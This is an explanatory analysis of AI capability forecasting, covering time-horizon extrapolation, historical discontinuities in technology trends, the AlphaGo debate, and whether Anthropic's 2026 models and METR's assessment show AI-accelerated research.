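In all of these extrapolations, each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before. If doublings get shorter, the forecast moves much earlier. The AI Futures Project's model has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. According to the author's note for METR, changing that setting alone can move the arrival of the first "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's coding work, to anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

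A simple calculation shows how this happens. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, N doublings take

d × (1 − rᴺ) / (1 − r)

months. Going from 27 hours to 125 years of full-time work takes about 13.2 doublings. The dates below start from November 2026 with a first doubling of 3.6 months.

| Each doubling, compared with the one before | 125-year horizon reached in |
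|---|---|
| 20% shorter | spring 2028 |
| 10% shorter | early 2029 |
| Same length | late 2030 |
| 10% longer | mid-2034 |
| 20% longer | late 2041 |

If the first doubling takes d months and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before, with r below 1, then infinitely many doublings take d / (1 − r) months in total. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 36 months, in November 2029.

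Current measurements are not precise enough to distinguish between these rows. If each doubling is 10% shorter than the one before, the horizon doubles three times in just under ten months, growing 8-fold, compared with 6.5-fold if the doubling time stays constant. These results differ by about 20%, while METR's error bars have historically been a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models.

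Forecasters therefore have to choose the setting mostly by argument. The METR author finds it plausible that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, because an AI that could do anything a person can do would have no limit on task length. Cotra, drawing on a colleague's suggestion, adds that teams usually split a year-long project into shorter pieces, so an AI that can reliably do two-week tasks might also manage much longer projects. The measured horizon could then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. Shortages of chips, power or money could instead make each doubling take longer.

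The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also estimates timelines by comparing events with its *AI 2027* scenario. If events continue at about 65% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder arrives in 2028. This method avoids choosing a value for r directly, but the scenario depends on its own assumptions about how quickly progress will accelerate. Agreement between events and its early chapters is therefore only weak evidence for the later ones, where most of the acceleration happens.

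## Catalogues of past jumps above trend

A curve that has forecast well for years can still miss a sudden advance. Records of past technologies can show how often results have landed far above a trend and whether growth then returned to its old rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in April 2020, collects such cases. It examines how often other technologies have improved abruptly, to help judge whether AI might do the same.

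### How AI Impacts measured a jump

The researchers gathered about 90 suggested cases of abrupt progress. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with sudden changes, and offered bounties. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported bounties of $50 to $500 for a strong example. For each case they investigated, they looked for a measure with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day. They had not investigated, or not finished investigating, about 50 of the suggested cases.

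AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how they converted a jump into years of earlier progress:

years ahead = (new value − previous value) / r − years between them

Here r is the past rate of progress per year. Suppose a measure had been growing by 2 units a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years. That rise would have taken 100 years at the past rate, so the jump was 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the values.

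The researchers calculated r as the average rate between the previous data point and an earlier one, which they chose as the start of the current trend, rather than by fitting a line. They usually treated a trend as linear if it did not curve upwards, and tended to treat ambiguous cases as exponential. If progress seemed to have moved to a faster rate, they started a new trend at the third point of the faster period.

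They called a jump of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large". One researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend.

The calculation starts from the last data point, not from a trend line. If a technology makes no progress for a century and then catches up to its earlier trend all at once, the calculated jump is zero.

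### A jump in computer chess

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played chess programs against one another. The ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score ten times the opponent's. The best program's rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, or 56.7 points a year. A year later the best rating was 3238, a gain of 303 points:

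303 / 56.7 − 1 = 4.3 years

Some of this gain came from hardware. In 2008 the association began using a faster computer around the time it added a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3. The average program on its list gained about 120 points, which leaves roughly 183 for the better software.

The start date matters too. From 2001 to 2007 the top programs all ran on the same type of computer, so their progress in those years came from software alone.

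| Start of the past trend | Past rate, points per year | Years ahead, whole jump | Years ahead, software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 56.7 | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 2001 | 37.7 | 7.0 | 3.9 |

The four results range from 2.2 to 7 years, but the lowest and highest mix software and hardware gains inconsistently. The 2.2-year figure compares a gain from software with a past rate that included better hardware, and the 7-year figure does the reverse. The two consistent comparisons give about four years, well short of a substantial jump. To be ten years ahead, the best rating would have had to rise by 624 points in one year.

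### Other start dates, curves and metrics

Whether land speed records show any substantial jumps depends on the start date of the trend. Measured against the average rate since the first record, no car was more than ten years ahead of trend. When AI Impacts split the history into several straight trends, it found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Records had recently been rising by only 1.8 miles per hour each year when the first jet-propelled cars arrived, and the same advance equals more years of progress when the past rate is slow.

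The shape of the curve matters even more for the *Great Eastern*, an enormous British steamship of 1858. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships. But the navy's ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* tests three versions of one metric. In the annual ImageNet competition, the best entry mislabelled 28.2% of images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% in 2012. It was three years ahead of the earlier trend on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm, and six on its reciprocal. AI Impacts prefers the last two, because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

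There were only two earlier competitions, so the past rate of improvement is based on a single year's change. If the best entry of 2011 had mislabelled 27% of images, AlexNet would have been more than ten years ahead on the logarithmic scale. In *performance trends in ai*, srconstantin (2017) calls AlexNet a discontinuity because it stands out from a roughly straight line in log error from 2010 to 2016. This is compatible with AI Impacts' result, since a four-year jump is easy to see on a chart but falls below a ten-year threshold.

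Whether an invention counts as a jump above trend can also depend on the metric. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of a short message 2,085 years ahead of trend. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts found no substantial jump in transmission rate multiplied by distance, a broader measure of telecommunications.

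### What the catalogue found

AI Impacts completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends. One event can cause jumps in several trends, so the table counts both.

| | Substantial (10 years or more) | Large (100 years or more) | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The ten events in the last column include the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and a superconductor discovered in 1987. On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps, but these accounted for 14% of the trend's total progress.

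Chess and image recognition were the only AI trends, and neither had a substantial jump. Three telecommunications series (all technologies since 1840, optical fibre, and transatlantic cables) had none either. No completed case study covers the speed or cost of computers.

The smooth AI results are weaker evidence than they look, because ten years is a very high threshold in a fast-moving field. Training compute has grown about 4.4 times a year, so a model ten years ahead of that trend would use nearly three million times the expected compute. Even AlphaGo Zero's training compute, as first estimated, was only about three years ahead of the trend through the other records. A jump of one or two years could make an AI forecast wrong, and the catalogue doesn't systematically count jumps that small.

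### Why it does not give a base rate

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the share it found is probably too high for technology in general. It describes its results as a loose upper bound for similar trends. But it studied only short periods of some trends and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

The number of jumps found also depends on how thoroughly people search. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written before the investigation was complete, called jumps of more than ten years rare. AI Impacts had verified around five by then. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace explains that the number later grew because people sent better suggestions and because a more systematic method found many jumps that nobody would notice by eye.

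Sparse data can also create apparent jumps. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to be more than 1,000 years ahead of trend, but AI Impacts suspects that missing records made fast, gradual progress look like two leaps. Its series on book production has one point every 50 or 100 years, so a jump of 100 years may mean that progress came only one data point early.

The cases are also not independent. Four of the ten events with large, robust jumps came from three overlapping series on the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other metrics. Anyone who wanted a base rate for AI would first have to decide which group an AI benchmark resembles.

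### Was AlphaGo above the trend in computer Go?

People have argued in much the same terms about DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, although Go is not in the catalogue. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. The president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength", and Rémi Coulom, who designed the rival program Crazy Stone, had expected such a result to take another decade.

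In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published in March 2016, Miles Brundage argued that much of AlphaGo's jump above trend might disappear after adjusting for hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo had learned from a large set of human games, and its team of 15 to 20 people was far bigger than those behind earlier Go programs. The trend was already rising before AlphaGo, since Facebook's program had improved by two or three amateur ranks in a few months with only one or two people working on it.

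Brundage's main evidence was about hardware. The ratings below come from DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo.

| Program | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | none | 1929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

With one GPU, AlphaGo was about 250 points ahead of Crazy Stone. The largest version was about 1,240 points ahead, so by this comparison, extra hardware accounts for four-fifths of the gap. srconstantin used the same argument and also concluded that deep learning had not clearly beaten the trend in Go.

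The second GPU weakens this argument. It added 557 points and put AlphaGo about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone on a machine that many research groups could have afforded. Facebook's program used up to 64 GPUs and still played at a strong amateur level. AlphaGo's neural networks also beat existing programs without the search through possible moves that those programs relied on. Better methods probably explain much more of the gap than the one-GPU comparison suggests.

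Adjusting for effort helps to explain why AlphaGo was so strong, but a forecaster in 2014 could have made this adjustment only by predicting that a company would put a large team on the problem. Brundage thought this was foreseeable. About a year before AlphaGo's announcement, the game-AI researcher Michael Bowling had told him that superhuman Go was at most five years away.

Whether AlphaGo was early also depends on the last year of data included in the trend. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, or about 2015. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player. AlphaGo was therefore slightly late by the 2011 trend. However, progress slowed after 2011, and an extrapolation that included the slow years would have given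 a later date. Brundage estimated that AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule" before any adjustment. A lead of that size would not count as a substantial jump in AI Impacts' catalogue.

### Growth after a jump

Grace suggests that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Grace found a relatively sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest known temperature for a superconductor rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

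The method produces part of this pattern. Suppose a measure that has grown by 2 units a year starts growing by a steady 20, with a new record every two years. The first record after the change is 40 units higher, which is 20 years of progress at the old rate made in two years, so it counts as an 18-year jump. AI Impacts starts a new trend only at the third point, so the second record counts as a jump too. The 14 trends also show only that a change of rate usually comes with a jump, not that a jump usually leads to a change of rate. With 88 jumps in 20 trends, there may be many that no change of rate followed.

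Some jumps were clearly not followed by rapid progress. Shipbuilders took about 40 years to exceed the size of the *Great Eastern*, which lost money and never filled its holds. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, argues that technologies usually improve very quickly after their first version. That pattern fits superconductors better than the *Great Eastern*, which used existing technology on an unusual scale. It also fits Go, where the October 2017 version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the May 2017 version, a gain of about 360 Elo points.

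In chess, the 2008 jump only brought progress forward. The best rating then stayed almost flat, and by the end of 2012 it was 3221, within three points of the 1984–2007 trend line. The best program passed 3500 in 2018. A forecaster who extended the 1984–2007 line would have predicted that rating by the end of 2017, while one who started from the 2008 record and kept the old rate would have predicted it in mid-2013.

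## Judging a new result when it arrives

The 2008 chess ratings looked like a leap when they appeared, and it took four more years of ratings to show that the progress had come early. Anyone judging a new AI model on its release date has no later results to compare it with. A single result above the trend line could reflect a faster trend, a one-time jump or a lucky measurement.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a useful case because four comparable Anthropic models followed within four months. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

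### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few benchmarks link the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic fits the trend only to its own record-setting models, using each model's score at its best setting.

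Anthropic tracks the slope of the capability trend to see whether AI is speeding up its research. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. If capabilities are not accelerating, the company can be fairly sure that AI is not accelerating them. If the slope steepens, the company needs to look more closely at the cause.

To measure acceleration, Anthropic fitted two lines and calculated the ratio of their slopes, as Epoch AI had done in December 2025. It put the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, instead of searching for the best-fitting breakpoint, and got ratios from 1.86 to about 4.3. The table shows the two latest breakpoints, with slopes in points per year.

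| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio | Records after the breakpoint | Days covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 2 | 134 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 1 | 61 |

### A slope from one model

With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it. The second line starts where the first one ends and is fitted to a single point, so it passes exactly through that point. This leaves no residual for judging how reliable the slope is.

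Dividing by 61 days also magnifies every error. If Mythos Preview's score is one point too high, the slope after Opus 4.6 is six points a year too steep. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the same error makes the slope only about two points a year too steep. Anthropic later gave a 95% interval of 156.2 to 162.8 around a score of 158.9. Across that interval alone, the slope after Opus 4.6 varies by about 40 points a year.

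A new model's release date affects the slope as much as its score does. In its system card for Opus 4.7, published nine days after it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted a single line to its eight records up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lay 5.8 points above it. Adding the 2.3 points that the line gains in the 61 days between the two models gives a rise of 8.1 points since Opus 4.6, or about 48 points a year. That is well below 67.4, perhaps because Anthropic had updated its data or plotted the model at an earlier date. If Anthropic had released a model with the same score on 24 February, when its staff began using an early version, the slope would have been 156 points a year. If it had released the model a month later than it did, the slope would have been 32 points a year.

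Even a steady trend can produce a high ratio in this test. Anthropic's records on the public ECI scatter by about 1.3 points around a straight line. With that much scatter and a true slope of 14 points a year, the slope estimated after a breakpoint at the second-to-last model would typically be off by about nine points a year, so a ratio of two would not be remarkable.

The distance above the line is more informative than the ratio. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at 13.6 points a year. The bottom of its interval is still about three points above the line, so measurement error of the kind Anthropic estimated does not explain the result. But Anthropic calculated the interval by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of its benchmarks, which cannot show how different benchmarks would have changed the result. Anthropic calls the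 choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, and most of the benchmarks it had were too easy for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also checked its method by refitting the index at each past release date with only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. The card describes this check but doesn't give its result.

### Anthropic's explanation

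Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the earlier, weaker AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

Anthropic also points out that the slope doesn't measure what Mythos Preview itself can contribute, because any help from AI in building it would have come from earlier models. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. When the company followed up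 early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had first thought.

The productivity argument is open to dispute. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that making staff four times as productive would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75, close to Anthropic's threshold. But the survey was informal, and staff had to guess how they would have worked without AI.

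None of this shows what the next model would do, because a human discovery can raise capabilities once or be the first of several that raise them.

### The next four models

Anthropic's next releases provided the missing evidence. The distances for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 are Anthropic's own figures. The other distances come from extending Anthropic's slope of 13.6 points a year.

| Model | Release in 2026 | AECI | Points above the earlier line |
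|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.9 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 154.1 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 155.5 | about 0.8 |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | about 5.8 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 162.1 | about 5.0 |

These scores come from different versions of the data. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for previous launches, and recalculated two older models' scores on the same 11. Mythos Preview's score fell from about 161 on the April chart to 158.3, a shift half the size of the jump under discussion. Gaps between models on the same set are more stable. Mythos Preview led Opus 4.7 by 4.2 points on the smaller set and by about 4.5 in the earlier calculation.

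Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed close to the old trend line. This was weak evidence against a faster trend, because Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of larger models and the Opus models did not. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz took the Opus result as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because of its larger size. He also thought Anthropic had probably waited longer to evaluate Mythos Preview than it had with other models.

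Mythos 5 was a fairer test because it came from the same class as Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and progress then continued at 13.6 points a year, a model released 63 days later should score 161.3, which is what Mythos 5 scored. A slope of 67.4 points a year predicts 170.5, far above the new model's 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4. A slope of 28.8 predicts 163.9, which is inside the interval. Mythos 5 is therefore strong evidence against the larger of the two accelerations but only weak evidence against the smaller.

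In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the general-use version of the same model, Anthropic interprets the result as an upward shift in the old trend. It argues that if each model were helping to build the next one faster, Mythos 5 would have been further above the line than Mythos Preview.

Refitting the two lines also points to a single jump. With the breakpoint kept at Opus 4.6 and the earlier line held fixed, the later slope falls from about 48 points a year to 34 when Mythos 5 is added, and then to 28 when Opus 5 is added. The slope would have stayed near 48 if the faster trend had lasted, but it declines after a single jump because the fit spreads the same few-point gain over a longer period.

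Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old line, and thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes it as the first on the newer, higher line. If size alone explained Mythos Preview's lead, an Opus-sized model should have stayed on the lower line. An analyst who followed only the Opus class would have seen nothing unusual in April and then, in July, a gain of 6.6 points over 57 days, although some of that gain may come from the change of benchmarks.

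Opus 5 had the highest score so far, but its lead of 0.8 points over Mythos 5 was well within the margin of error. Anthropic called the evidence inconclusive and did not interpret the result as a further change in slope. It also left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation.

### Anthropic's trend and the industry's trend

Some sceptics argued that Mythos Preview was on trend once its AECI score was converted to the public ECI scale. Ramez Naam, the critic of METR's chart, used a Claude model to do the conversion and got a less impressive result. At least one of the converted scores, for Claude 3 Opus, did not match the published one.

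A rough conversion still supports the conclusion. On the set of 11 evaluations, the AECI scores of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are about two points below their public scores. If the same gap applies to Mythos Preview, its public score would be about 160.3. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI's trend for leading models from all companies is at 159.5 on the day of the announcement. Mythos Preview would have set a record, but it would have been less than one point above that trend.

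Both verdicts can be right because they are based on different comparison classes. The table applies the public scores to each. Anthropic's own line is fitted to the nine record-setting Claude models from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.6 and rises 14.0 points a year.

| Model | Public ECI | Distance from Anthropic's own line | Distance from the all-company line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | +0.1 | −3.9 |
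| Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | +0.3 | −3.8 |
| Fable 5 | 162.5 | +4.6 | +0.5 |
| Opus 5 | 161.6 | +2.0 | −2.1 |

Fable 5 lies just outside the 95% prediction interval for Anthropic's models, which extends 3.9 points either side of the line. The jump therefore appears on public benchmarks as well, and Anthropic's private tests did not create it. But Anthropic had been behind the leaders, and the jump brought it level with them. It was a large step for one company and an ordinary step for the industry. (Fable 5 is one of the points in the all-company fit, which pulls that line slightly towards it.)

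Thezvi considers the comparison within Claude models the correct one. That is reasonable for Anthropic's question of whether its own research has sped up, but the trend line across all companies is the right one for forecasting the best model available anywhere.

Public scores also change over time. Epoch AI's data gave Opus 4.8 a score of 157.7 in September, while Epoch AI's page *Claude Opus 4.8* gives 160. The page ranks the model 21st, but only seven models scored higher in September, so the page is probably newer. The 2.3-point difference equals about two months of progress. Comparing a new score with an old trend line can therefore show a jump in progress that didn't happen.

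### Two bands and one model

The all-company line is one of two that Epoch AI published with its September data. The record among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first ones came out in September 2024. The record among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, except seven named models, and every later model as reasoning.

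Around each line is a band that should contain the next record with 90% probability. To draw it, Epoch AI refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the scores. Each refit gives an intercept a, a slope b and a typical scatter s, and from these a range of plausible scores at date t. Epoch AI averages the 500 distributions:

probability of a score below x = average of T((x − a − bt) / s)

T is the cumulative distribution of Student's t. The band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the average. Each refit uses s alone and omits the terms for error in the fitted line that the standard prediction interval formula includes. By the end of 2026, those terms would widen the scatter part of the reasoning band by about a quarter, although the differences between the 500 refits make up for some of that missing width.

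OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December 2024, scored 142.7. The two bands give opposite verdicts on it.

| Comparison class | Line on that date | 90% band | Verdict on o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 141.0 | about 138 to 144 | on trend |
| Non-reasoning models | 134.3 | about 129 to 139 | far above trend |

The difference comes entirely from the choice of class. Measurement error cannot explain it, because even the lower end of o1's interval, 140.9, is above the non-reasoning band.

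Nobody could have used the reasoning band in December 2024, because o1-mini had set the only earlier record by a reasoning model and a slope needs at least two points. The non-reasoning band wasn't available then either, since it includes two records set after o1. A refit to the eight non-reasoning records from before o1's release predicts 133.4, with a 90% interval of 128.8 to 137.9. By that test, o1 was clearly above trend when it was released, and calling it on trend relies on knowledge of later models.

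A change of trend can start with a result that looks like ordinary scatter. The first reasoning model, o1-mini, was at 136.6, four points above the line for non-reasoning models but still inside the line's band, which reached 137.7.

### When the test has too few hard tasks

METR's time horizon had a bigger measurement problem than either index. The interval for Opus 4.6 already ranged from 5 to 66 hours, and Mythos Preview then reached the top of METR's task range, about 16 hours.

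A horizon estimate needs failures as well as successes. Suppose a test has 20 tasks of 16 hours each, and every doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third, roughly as in METR's curve for Opus 4.6. A model that passes 12 tasks has a horizon of 32 hours, one that passes 14 has a horizon of 68 hours, and one that passes 16 has a horizon of 171 hours. Every two extra successes more than double the estimate, and all three estimates are longer than any task in the test.

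When a model scores near the top of a test's range, the score gives a fairly reliable minimum for its ability but almost no maximum, so the result could fit either the old trend or a much faster one. Distinguishing between them requires harder tasks, such as those METR added later in 2026.

### Alarmed and sceptical readings

People who were alarmed by Mythos Preview took the slope ratios at face value. At the middle of Anthropic's range, progress would be about three times as fast as before, and the time horizon would double every month instead of every three months. If we start from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours and convert the AECI jump into doublings, we get a horizon of about 87 hours in April. Seven more doublings would bring it to 11,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. In November, METR estimated a horizon of 27 hours for the best public models,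 though on a new set of tasks.

A better argument for alarm is that one skill can jump while an index that averages many skills rises steadily. Anthropic tested whether models could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences absent, and the models' AECI scores were a poor guide to the results. Opus 4.7 succeeded in 1.2% of trials and Mythos Preview in 70.8%, although their AECI scores differed by only 4.2 points. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the AECI but succeeded in 52% of trials, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on security tasks.

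Sceptics had good reasons to doubt that the pace of progress had changed. The highest ratio depended on one model, the jump was ordinary by the industry's standards, and the next two Opus models were on the old trend line. Events up to July mostly support the sceptics, but there is less support for the view that nothing unusual happened, since Mythos 5 and Opus 5 both stayed about five points above Anthropic's earlier trend. A company that gains five months on its earlier trend and keeps them has made real progress, even if it then advances at the same speed as before. A model that is on the trend can still be dangerous, because steady progress also crosses dangerous thresholds.

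### An order of checks

These cases support checking a new result in the following order.

1. **Measurement error.** Find the interval around the new score and count the tasks or benchmarks hard enough for the model to fail. If the interval includes the old line, the result is not yet evidence of a change. Old and new scores should come from the same version of the index.
2. **Comparison class.** Choose it from the question, before looking at the distance from the line. One company's models, one size of model and the whole industry can each give a different answer.
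3. **A prediction made beforehand.** A line fitted after the release already contains the new point. Epoch AI's September band gives 166.2 to 176.3 for a record set on 31 December 2026, on the scale of that month's data.
4. **A one-off jump or a new slope.** Two lines that have to meet will turn any jump into a change of slope, so the analyst should also fit a jump followed by the old slope. A single new point cannot separate the two, but each gives a different forecast for the next model.
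5. **Later points.** After a one-off jump the distance from the old line stays about the same, and after a change of slope it grows. Anthropic's lead over its earlier AECI trend was 5.8 points in April and about 5.0 in July. o1 was 8.4 points above the non-reasoning line in December 2024, and by June 2026 Fable 5 was almost 19 points above the same line extended.

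## Results from models that have not been released

Later models show whether a jump was a one-time event, but the public sees them only when a company decides to release them. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. A chart in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* marks the model twice, when staff got access and when it was released.

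### How release decisions select the points

A company may hold a model back because it costs too much to run or needs more safety work, and may never release it. A trend based on released models therefore follows the best model available to outsiders, which can be months behind the best model in existence.

Suppose the score of a company's best internal model follows the line a + bt, and the company releases each model L years after finishing it. The best public score at date t is then

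public score = a + b(t − L)

A constant release delay lowers the public trend line by the slope times the delay, but doesn't change the slope. Anthropic's earlier AECI trend rose 13.6 points a year, so a three-month delay would lower the line by 3.4 points. If the delay grows by one month every year, the public slope is about 8% too low. If progress inside the company speeds up, the public line doesn't get steeper until the delay has passed.

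Leaving out a model that lies on the trend line changes the slope very little, but companies don't choose which models to release at random. They have less reason to release a model that is no better than its predecessor, so public data contain few failures. They may also hold back a much stronger model because it is dangerous or expensive, which removes a high point at the end of the series, where it would affect the slope most.

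An analyst who adds internal models also has to date them consistently. If public models are dated by release and internal models by the end of training, the internal ones appear too early. With a two-month gap between the end of training and release, an internal model exactly on the trend of 13.6 points per year would appear 2.3 points above it. A year after a breakpoint, that error alone could produce a slope ratio of almost 1.2.

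### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The staff held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and staff numbers. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic also offered a job to one team member, who declined it and whose work was reviewed by a colleague without the conflict of interest.

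The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training ended in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022. A strong model that early would flatten the older part of a long series and so raise the slope ratio, but it falls outside METR's main comparison period, which starts in March 2024.

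METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also judged more broadly that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate is close to the 1.9 ratio of fitted slopes, but it is the opinion of most of the staff on the project, who disagreed among themselves and relied partly on evidence they could not publish.

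The ratio also depends on the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative choices gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Part of the difference may also be due to Anthropic catching up with other companies, since Mythos Preview was a large step for Anthropic but an ordinary one for the industry.

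### From 1.7 to 1.9

Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, had given a ratio of about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference to including newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The table uses 13.6 points a year as the earlier rate and shows how much this difference changes a forecast.

| Slope ratio | Points per year | Months to gain 30 points |
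|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (earlier trend continues) | 13.6 | 26.5 |
| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 20.4 | 17.6 |
| 1.7 (Haiku 5.5 system card) | 23.1 | 15.6 |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate) | 25.8 | 13.9 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 38.1 | 9.5 |

The added models bring the date forward by less than two months, while METR's interval spans about eight months. Since 1.7 is well inside that interval, the increase doesn't by itself show that progress sped up again in the autumn. The new models matter more for determining what kind of change took place.

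### One step or a steeper slope?

Thezvi writes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step at Mythos Preview, with no change in the rate before or after it, but that the internal models rule this out. To test the first half of this argument, the table compares how far the public models' AECI scores are above Anthropic's earlier line with two predictions: a single step of 5.5 points, and a slope 1.9 times as steep from 1 October 2025.

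| Date in 2026 | Model | Actual distance | Single step | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | about 5.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 |
| 24 July | Opus 5 | about 5.0 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 1 October | none public | | 5.5 | 12.2 |

The public models fit the step better, because their lead did not grow between April and July. Opus 5 is weaker evidence than the others because it may not have been the best model Anthropic had. It belongs to a smaller class than the Mythos models, and Anthropic finished training Model 2 in the same month.

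By October the two predictions differ by almost seven points, which is more than the error of about ±4 points that Anthropic gave for Mythos 5. Results from models that finished training in September or October are therefore much better evidence of which prediction is more accurate than results from any model released by July.

A slope ratio above 1 does not rule out a step, because fitting two lines that have to meet turns a step into a steeper slope. One refit sets the breakpoint at 1 October 2025, holds the earlier line fixed, and places Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on it. Adding only the three public models in the table gives a ratio of 1.5, so the fit shows acceleration even though those models' lead over the earlier line stays flat.

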